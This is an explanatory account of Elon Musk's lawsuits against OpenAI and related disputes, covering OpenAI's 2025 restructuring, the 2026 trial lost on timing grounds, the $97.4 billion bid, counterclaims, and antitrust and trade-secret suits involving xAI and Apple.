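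In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit lost control of the company. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's requirement that departing employees promise never to criticise it.

California declined to join Musk's lawsuit. He and Zilis had applied for "relator status", which would have let them sue with the state's authority, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's office turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). But Bonta was reviewing OpenAI's plans himself, as was the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company.

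The restructuring that followed in October turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation still controls the company because it appoints the directors. In return for its shares, it gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap. Whether this was a good deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns, since the cap would have mattered only if investors made enormous returns.

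Neither attorney general objected. The jury never heard this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention that negotiations had taken place, but not how they ended, because nobody from either office would be in court to answer questions. The two offices had not decided Musk's case in any event, and California and OpenAI had specified in their agreement that it had no impact on any other case.

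### From 26 claims to two

On 1 May 2025 the judge dismissed several claims, including false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty, but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims continue. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that she kept the unjust enrichment claim because Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants kept the benefit of a scheme to solicit money and then take the venture private. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true. In August she dismissed three more claims for good, two of them for racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

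OpenAI and Microsoft next asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. The judge refused on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she found the evidence about a trust unclear enough to need a trial. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because some of his money had reached it through intermediaries. But she narrowed some of the claims against Microsoft, according to Law360.

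Musk dropped the fraud claims on 24 April, three days before jury selection. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported that he wanted to "streamline" the case. Without those claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman were lying when they made their promises. He still accused OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping OpenAI commit the breach.

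### What Musk asked for

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk was responsible for 50–75% of OpenAI's value. He applied that range to the gains of OpenAI and Microsoft and arrived at a total of as much as $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had donated.

Wazzan based the percentage on four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for Musk in a 2017 table of shareholdings
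- Musk's current stake in xAI
- his contributions other than money

The judge let him testify, reasoning that the defendants' objections concerned how much weight his opinion deserved. It probably deserved little weight. Musk provided much of the early money, but OpenAI raised far more after he left. The 2017 table came from a deal the founders never made, and xAI is a different company. It is also odd to measure the harm of abandoning a nonprofit by the shares Musk might have owned in a for-profit.

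On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before jury selection, Musk changed the remedies he was seeking. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, that Altman lose his seat on the board, and that the for-profit conversion be reversed. Musk's *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) relied on a California law that gives courts broad power to correct a breach of a charitable trust. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" intended to "recast his public narrative", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). The timing supports OpenAI's complaint, but the new request suited Musk's legal theory better than the old one, since money held in a charitable trust is dedicated to the charity's purpose and does not belong to the donor.

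### The trial

In March the judge planned a single trial with nine jurors and gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). In April she split the trial into liability and remedies phases and made the jury advisory (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, 2026). She could adopt or reject the jury's verdict, and she would decide the main financial questions herself.

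Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April, and accused Altman and Brockman of looting a charity. His side also relied on witnesses who doubted Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had deceived senior leaders and was "creating chaos", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She also said she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023. Her testimony was relevant to Altman's credibility but did little to establish what he had promised Musk.

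OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, that he left when he did not get his way, and that the company needed investors to compete with Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments violated any commitment. The Ringer (2026) quotes a count of 150 to 200 answers like "I don't recall" during the trial, nearly all from Musk's side.

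The judge kept human extinction out of the case. Musk had hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* she allowed him to testify that AI was powerful, that it carried risks of misuse and malfunction, and that companies had strong incentives to race ahead despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, which he had not analysed and did not adopt as his own. During the trial, she repeated that existential risk was outside the trial's scope.

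She did allow questions about xAI, because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were at issue. On 30 April OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own model on their output. Musk said that AI companies generally did this. When asked whether that meant yes, he answered, "Partly." The admission showed that xAI had benefited from the company he was suing, by doing what xAI's own Grok 2 licence forbids. It had no direct bearing on whether OpenAI had broken a promise in 2019.

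### Why Musk lost

OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, counted from when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm. The Ringer refers to limits of two and three years. California usually allows two years for unjust enrichment, so the three-year limit presumably applied to the charitable trust claim. Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates would be 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim.

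| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Brockman tells Musk that investors are keen and that Altman is working on a new way to raise money |
| March 2019 | Altman sends Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company |
| September 2020 | Musk posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| 5 August 2021 | Three-year cut-off |
| 5 August 2022 | Two-year cut-off |
| October 2022 | Musk calls OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch" |
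| 2023 | Musk concludes that OpenAI is becoming a for-profit and hires lawyers to investigate |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |

Musk sued in time on both claims if he first had reason to know of the harm in October 2022, but too late on both if he had reason to know in 2020. In the latter case, the claims would have been late even if the date of his first lawsuit, 29 February 2024, had counted, because the September 2020 post was more than three years earlier.

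Musk testified that he had gone through three phases and only in the third, from about 2022, became convinced that OpenAI was being run for profit. He could also argue that the real harm came later, with Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023 and then the full restructuring. This is a reasonable argument about the 2018 and 2019 messages. OpenAI had not yet created the for-profit in 2018, and in 2019 it told him the nonprofit would stay in control and profits would be limited, so a donor could have accepted that arrangement and later objected to what it became.

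The 2020 post is much harder to dismiss, because Musk was already saying publicly that a for-profit company had captured the charity he had funded, which is close to what he alleged in court four years later. His early complaints made his case difficult, since they were good evidence both that he cared about the nonprofit promise and that he had waited too long to sue.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline. The judge accepted the verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk or whether a charitable trust had ever existed.

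Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the jury had not reached the merits, but that means it also did not find that anyone stole anything. He said the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities". That seems exaggerated, since a trial court's finding about when one donor knew of a harm does not bind other courts. The judge had also accepted in 2025 that a donor could sue over a charitable trust, which helps future donors more than the verdict hurts them.

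Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's headline says he "appeals", but the article reports only that he intended to. An appeal would be difficult to win because appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when Musk knew of the harm. Judge Gonzalez Rogers also said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's answer to that question.

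Musk's antitrust claims also remained open, which could delay an appeal, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved the whole case or entered a separate judgment on part of it. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported on the day of the verdict that his lawyers were preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase on those claims. The trial had not helped the antitrust claims, as the judge said she had learned from it that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

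## The $97.4 billion bid and the lawsuits between the companies

Musk offered to buy the nonprofit's assets while Judge Gonzalez Rogers was still deciding whether to block OpenAI's restructuring. On 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, his lawyers sent OpenAI's board a four-page letter of intent proposing a price of $97.375 billion, which the press rounded to $97.4 billion. The bidders were xAI and investment firms including Baron Capital, Valor Management, Atreides Management and Vy Fund III. OpenAI (2025) later described the investors as close associates of Musk, some with large stakes in his other companies.

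Musk's group offered to buy what the nonprofit owned, chiefly its control of the for-profit arm and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Microsoft and the other investors would presumably have kept their stakes, but Musk's group would have run the company. In its letter, the group promised to pay in cash, asked for access to OpenAI's books and staff, and gave the board until 10 May to respond, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*.

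Altman refused on X the same day and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. On 12 February, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its plan to separate the for-profit from the nonprofit (Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025)). According to eWeek, they wrote that if the separation went ahead, the charity should receive as much as an independent buyer would pay. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February.

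OpenAI's lawyers argued that the letter showed the injunction request was an attempt to undermine a competitor. Musk's claim that OpenAI's assets belonged to charity was compatible with his offer to buy them for a group of private investors, though the combination looked odd. A charity may sell what it owns for a fair price and spend the money on its purpose. The bid is harder to reconcile with Musk's stated fear of one company controlling AGI, since it would have put both OpenAI and xAI under his control.

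In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed in a court filing that Musk had also approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about helping finance the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. Two months before the bid, Meta had asked California to stop OpenAI's conversion.

### Why a bid that was sure to fail could matter

Under OpenAI's plan at the time, the nonprofit would have exchanged its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in a new public benefit corporation. A charity that gives up an asset must receive fair value for it, and a state attorney general can object if it does not. But nobody had ever sold control of OpenAI, so there was no market price to check the exchange against. The investors and employees on the other side of the deal would own more of the new company if the nonprofit received less.

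The public cash offer gave the attorneys general a price to compare with any other deal the board accepted. If the board had accepted shares worth $40 billion, for example, they could have asked why it had turned down $97 billion. Musk's lawyer also said the group would match or exceed any higher bid. OpenAI could have answered that control was not for sale at any price, but that would have been awkward if its own plan ended the nonprofit's control.

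OpenAI acknowledged that this could happen when it complained in court that Musk was trying to "artificially" raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. The nonprofit was one of the three OpenAI entities making the complaint, although a charity normally benefits when someone values its property more highly. The complaint makes sense only if the bid was not genuine, because a price nobody intends to pay is weak evidence of what an asset is worth.

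In January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $130 billion. That valuation and Musk's $97.4 billion bid measure different things, so the $33 billion difference does not mean that the nonprofit gained that amount by refusing him.

| | Musk's bid | The OpenAI Foundation's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| Amount | $97.4 billion in cash | About $130 billion in shares |
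| What the amount covers | The nonprofit's assets, including control of the company | 26% of the company's shares |
| Who controls the company | Musk's group | The Foundation |
| Valuation of the whole company | $157 billion at the latest funding round | About $500 billion |
| Amount as a share of that valuation | 62% | 26% |

Most of the increase came from OpenAI's growth. At the $157 billion valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth about $41 billion, less than half of Musk's offer. But that valuation was already out of date when he bid. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the end of March 2025, and Musk's bid was about 32% of that.

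The Foundation also kept the control it would have sold to Musk, so the $130 billion understates what it has now. But its shares could fall in value, whereas Musk was offering cash.

It is unclear whether the bid changed the outcome. On 5 May 2025, five days before the letter's deadline, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. This met part of Musk's condition, but the rest of the restructuring went ahead and he continued his lawsuit. The attorneys general had begun reviewing the plan before he bid. The bid may have strengthened their position in the negotiations, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

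### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025. It accused them of unfair competition under California law and of wrongfully interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages, including punitive damages, and for an order to stop Musk from doing it again.

OpenAI called the bid a sham and gave several reasons:

- The letter contained no evidence that the bidders had the money.
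- The bidders had not examined the business. The letter said the price was partly based on financial projections, which OpenAI says it had never published or given to them.
- Ron Baron, whose firm was one of the bidders, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million. OpenAI says he also suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through legal discovery.
- The price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

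Baron's remarks are the strongest of this evidence because he was one of the bidders, although OpenAI was partly paraphrasing him. His $5 million was about 0.005% of the price. The lack of an examination proves little, because buyers often send a letter of intent first, and this letter asked for access to OpenAI's records. The joke fits the rounded figure of $97.4 billion better than the $97.375 billion in the letter. Musk may also have expected OpenAI to refuse and still have been happy to buy it at that price.

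In its counterclaims, OpenAI presented the bid as the latest step in a "campaign of harassment", in which it also included the 2023 pause letter, Musk's posts on X, and the state lawsuit he had withdrawn. It said his lawyer had demanded confidential records in 2023 without disclosing that Musk was building a competitor. It also said he had privately urged investors not to fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, and had asked the attorneys general to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets. The auction request suggests that his side wanted a market price for the assets, whether or not he expected to buy them.

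Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff responded that if the board had properly considered the bid, it would have seen how serious the offer was. He said it was telling that OpenAI regarded having to pay fair market value as interference. Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims. One issue was California's litigation privilege, which generally protects people from being sued over what they say in a lawsuit.

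Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed on 12 August 2025 (The Star, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). She found that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from arguing a case in court for the litigation privilege to apply (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). Her ruling allowed OpenAI to try to prove that the bid was a sham, but did not decide whether it was.

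The jury's verdict in May 2026 dealt only with whether Musk had sued in time, so it did not settle this either. OpenAI does not appear to have won, lost or withdrawn the counterclaims since then.

### The iPhone case

In August 2025, Musk's companies X Corp and xAI also sued OpenAI, along with Apple, in federal court in Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, so that Siri could pass a user's question to ChatGPT. Musk's companies claimed that this arrangement was exclusive and that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots.

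The theory is that people tend to use whatever is already built into their phones. If ChatGPT is the only chatbot built into the iPhone, OpenAI gets questions that might otherwise have gone to Grok or another competitor. It can use the extra traffic and revenue to improve ChatGPT, which makes it harder for the others to catch up. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple to make Google the default search engine.

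Exclusive contracts are common, however, and most are legal. Musk's companies have to show that this one closed off a substantial part of the market and harmed competition in general, not just Grok. Apple replied that its agreement with OpenAI was not exclusive and that it intended to work with other chatbot makers. OpenAI called the suit further harassment by Musk. iPhone owners could still download the Grok app, and much of the case therefore depends on how many people would have used Grok if Siri had offered it.

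In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI and did not explain why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Apple sued its co-defendant in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets.

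On 14 September 2026 X and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, asked the court to drop Apple from the case but said they would continue against OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). If Apple had agreed to add Grok to the iPhone, for instance, OpenAI could have said that its own deal with Apple had never prevented this.

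The judge first ordered the companies to show him the settlement privately. He then ruled that it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI and could stay confidential, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

The settlement could be costly for OpenAI, which is now the only defendant left in a case where Musk's companies are seeking billions of dollars. In a federal antitrust conspiracy, each participant is liable for all the damages, which the court triples. The court subtracts what other defendants have paid in settlements, but a defendant who loses at trial cannot make those who settled contribute more.

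### The trade-secret case

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain the secrets behind Grok. One of them was Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI accused of stealing confidential information.

Even if Li had taken secrets, that alone would not have made OpenAI liable. Companies may hire from competitors, and new employees may use their general skills and experience. xAI had to show that OpenAI itself did something wrong, such as encouraging Li to take the information, or acquiring or using it when it knew or should have known it was stolen.

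Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint but allowed it to file a second, which she dismissed on 15 June 2026 without permission to amend. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The ruling came before any trial, so it did not determine whether the employees had taken anything. xAI could continue the case only by appealing.

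In July OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, Stanciuc reported. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, but trade-secret law makes an exception for claims brought in bad faith. OpenAI therefore had to show that xAI had acted in bad faith, not just that it had lost twice. The money would mean little to either company, but a finding of bad faith would support OpenAI's claim that Musk uses lawsuits to harass it.

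### Agreement on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models, and Musk and Altman both publicly agreed. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

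Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, since competitors do not break antitrust law merely by holding the same opinion. Musk and Altman had posted separate endorsements of someone else's essay, and there is no sign that their companies signed a joint commitment. But the plaintiffs could cite Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.
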